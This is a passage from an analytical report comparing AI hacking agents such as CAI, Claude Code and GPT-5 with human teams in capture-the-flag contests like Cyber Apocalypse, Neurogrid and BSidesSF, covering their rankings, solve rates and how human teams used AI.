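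At AI vs. Humans, the top 33 teams (21% of active teams) each solved at least 19 of the 20 challenges. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI reached nearly the same position among active teams by solving only 20 of 62. The entrants differed, but the gap in the share of challenges solved is so large that most of it must come from the challenges themselves.

Missing a challenge also lowered a team's rank more in the smaller contest. CAI missed one there and finished behind the 19 human teams that, according to Hack The Box, solved them all. At Cyber Apocalypse, it missed 42 challenges and finished ahead of 3,135 active teams.

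In a later Hack The Box contest, Neurogrid, held in November 2025, AI teams and human-only teams competed in separate groups on the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI teams' success rate fell from 42.6% on very easy challenges to 20.1% on easy ones. The human teams' rate fell proportionally more, from 19.1% to 5.9%, so the AI teams' relative lead grew from about 2.2 times the human rate to about 3.4 times.

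This explanation fits CAI's results but not those of Palisade's agents. Claude Code finished one place behind CAI in the first contest and 1,637 places behind it in the second.

### What made Cyber Apocalypse harder for the agents

Difficulty was probably the most important cause. Anthropic's results from the same spring show that Claude did far worse in harder contests. It solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans and 32 of 41 at picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. In April it solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, two of the most demanding events of the year. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

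Palisade's agents also struggled with remote challenges, which their harness wasn't designed for. But even on local challenges, Claude Code solved at most 24%, compared with 95% at AI vs. Humans. Harder challenges or less effort by Palisade could explain the drop.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the harness explanation. The researchers ran four agent designs, each with three Claude models, on 17 new challenges from a university contest. Agents that combined long-range planning with good interactive tools did best, while those with restricted tools stopped making progress early. Some challenges that required a lot of interaction were hard for agents but manageable for people.

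CAI was better equipped. In a week of tests by its makers on Hack The Box's regular exercises, it took over 11 "machines", which are whole computers that players break into in several steps. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it beat the fastest human's time on only one of these machines, compared with 15 of 18 single challenges. CAI could work with remote systems, with some human feedback, but long chains of steps slowed it down.

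The wider range of categories probably mattered less. In the same tests, CAI did especially well in cryptography and web challenges and was less consistent in reverse engineering and forensics. AI vs. Humans had therefore tested it in one strong category and one weaker one, and Cyber Apocalypse added another strong one. At Neurogrid, the AI teams had a higher average success rate than the human teams in all nine categories, from 1.68 times the human rate in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding. CAI may still have had trouble in March with categories such as hardware or open-source intelligence, which aren't on Neurogrid's published challenge list.

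Team size explains little of the difference in results. Hack The Box notes that many top teams at AI vs. Humans had five members, but a team of two came second. The average team at Cyber Apocalypse was small too.

The difference between the human fields is harder to judge. AI vs. Humans attracted some very good players. When Petrov and Volkov asked human teams how they had matched the agents' speed, the players credited their long experience in professional competitions and their familiarity with standard techniques. Cyber Apocalypse had many more casual teams, but 49% of its registered teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 39% in AI vs. Humans.

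The AI field was weaker at Cyber Apocalypse. Only three of the seven agents from the smaller contest entered, although Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, writes that "the same agents" did much worse there. FCT and imperturbable, which had each solved 19 challenges in the smaller contest, did not enter. Cyber Apocalypse is also missing from Anthropic's list of the contests Claude entered. That left CAI and Claude Code as the only entrants that had done well the week before.

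### Did CAI improve in a week?

CAI's makers ran it for three hours in each contest, and stopping then hurt its final rank much more at Cyber Apocalypse than at AI vs. Humans. By their account, CAI was 6th when they stopped it at AI vs. Humans, and it finished 20th. It had only one challenge left to solve there, so it couldn't have gained much by continuing. At Cyber Apocalypse, it had 42 challenges left and fell from 22nd to 859th.

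Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see "a clear improvement" between the two runs and attribute it to upgrades in CAI's architecture. CAI solved 19 challenges and captured 19 flags in three hours of the smaller contest, compared with 20 challenges and 30 flags in three hours of Cyber Apocalypse.

CAI solved one more challenge at Cyber Apocalypse than at AI vs. Humans. The flag counts aren't comparable, because each challenge at AI vs. Humans had one flag and some at Cyber Apocalypse had several. Even the challenge counts are hard to compare, since CAI had nearly run out of challenges at AI vs. Humans and might have solved more if there had been more. At Cyber Apocalypse it had 62 to choose from, including plenty for beginners.

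The comparison could also be unfair to CAI, because Cyber Apocalypse had remote challenges and a wider range of categories. Solving 20 challenges there may have been a better performance than solving 19 in the smaller contest. The company may well have improved its system in a week, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that.

### What later contests add

Neurogrid was a much better test of whether agents could handle a long and varied contest. It had nine categories and four difficulty levels, and it ran for about three days. It also gave agents a standard interface for starting the challenges' machines and submitting flags, so teams had less work to do to connect their agents.

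CAI, by then redesigned for long runs, captured 41 of the 45 flags (91%) in 43 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 30 successful exploits in the first eight hours, which suggests about a quarter of the flags came later. A three-hour run would have missed many of the flags. The variety of challenges and the use of remote machines evidently did not remain obstacles, though CAI could also draw on eight months of progress in the underlying models.

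CAI took first place at Neurogrid against only other AI teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) reports that there were three challenges that no AI team solved.

The gap between typical and top teams was large here too. The AI teams' success rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across all active teams, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Hack The Box, which sells security training, concludes that companies should keep their best experts.

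Hack The Box describes the "AI teams" at Neurogrid as having humans in the loop, so the term is a loose one. 0ca, whose agent came fifth with 38 flags, didn't solve any challenges by hand but encouraged agents to try something new when they gave up. In one phase, 0ca worked more interactively with Claude and got five more solves. On the last day, 0ca tried OpenAI's Codex for the first time, and it solved four challenges, two of them rated hard. Using Codex earlier might have changed the result.

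Palisade got a much better result later in 2025 with hardly any harness. Reworr and colleagues either pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's highest-rated contests. It solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes. Only 8% of teams solved it, and their median solve came nearly six hours after its release.

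That is much better than Claude Code's finish in the bottom half of the active teams at Cyber Apocalypse, and it came against a stronger field. The people who pasted the challenges in also showed the model any error messages, which avoided some of the harness problem. But the evidence is fairly limited, because GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three contests it entered.

By spring 2026, agents could solve nearly all the challenges in moderately difficult contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything in that year's BSidesSF contest except a few open-source intelligence challenges. The winners ran several models on each challenge at once, while another model passed useful findings between them.

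Some agents still struggled in harder events. In July 2026 an AI entrant came 18th in the general division finals of Codegate, a South Korean contest. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, called the result disappointing and reported the view that AI still couldn't match human strategy on complex problems. However, one agent's result is weak evidence about the best models, given the cyber-range results that Kovacs reported in December.

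### AI use among the human teams

Comparing agents with human teams is harder when the human teams also use AI, which was already common in 2025. Include Security's author recalls seeing ChatGPT open on the screens of almost half the players at that year's BSidesSF contest. It could solve the easy challenges, which left players more time for the hard ones. At another event, Reworr and colleagues observed at least one in four participants using AI.

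Nobody published a similar count for Cyber Apocalypse. If the proportion was anything like that, CAI was competing partly against people using chatbots, and its rank understates how well it did against unaided humans.

The effect was much larger by 2026. At BSidesSF that year, 16 of 688 teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated the process. One player, writing for Include Security, came 5th in 2025 playing alone and estimates that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

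In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. That figure covers only accounts designated as agents. If a player got a flag from a chatbot and submitted it personally, it would count as a human submission, so the low figure doesn't show that AI did little of the work.

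The number of teams that solved every challenge in that contest rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Hack The Box does not attribute the increase to AI, because the challenges and the teams also changed.

People with an AI assistant don't necessarily do as well as an agent working alone. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 41 of the 95 participants joined the study and had access to an AI assistant. The best autonomous agent scored enough points to place second and cost $96 in model fees. Poor prompts and missing context often held the human players back more than the model's reasoning did.

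Debono argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that scoreboards in the usual format increasingly measure how much a team can spend on running models. The security company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for contests that try different formats. Debono gives the example of a shooting game in which teams write bots to beat each other, so a better solution keeps earning more.

An open online scoreboard from 2026 can still show whether an agent beats the teams that enter, but most of the strong teams now include AI. Measuring unaided human skill requires older results or a separate human field. Neurogrid had a separate human field, but keeping AI out of an online contest depends heavily on players following the rules.

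Some organisers have taken opposite approaches to AI. 안 (2026) reported in December, in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, that South Korea's government-backed AI hacking contest had its finalists build agents themselves. LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, banned language models from its 2026 final and held it in person, where a ban is easier to enforce. This gives a much cleaner human baseline, but a very small one, because only ten teams took part (EPFL, 2026).
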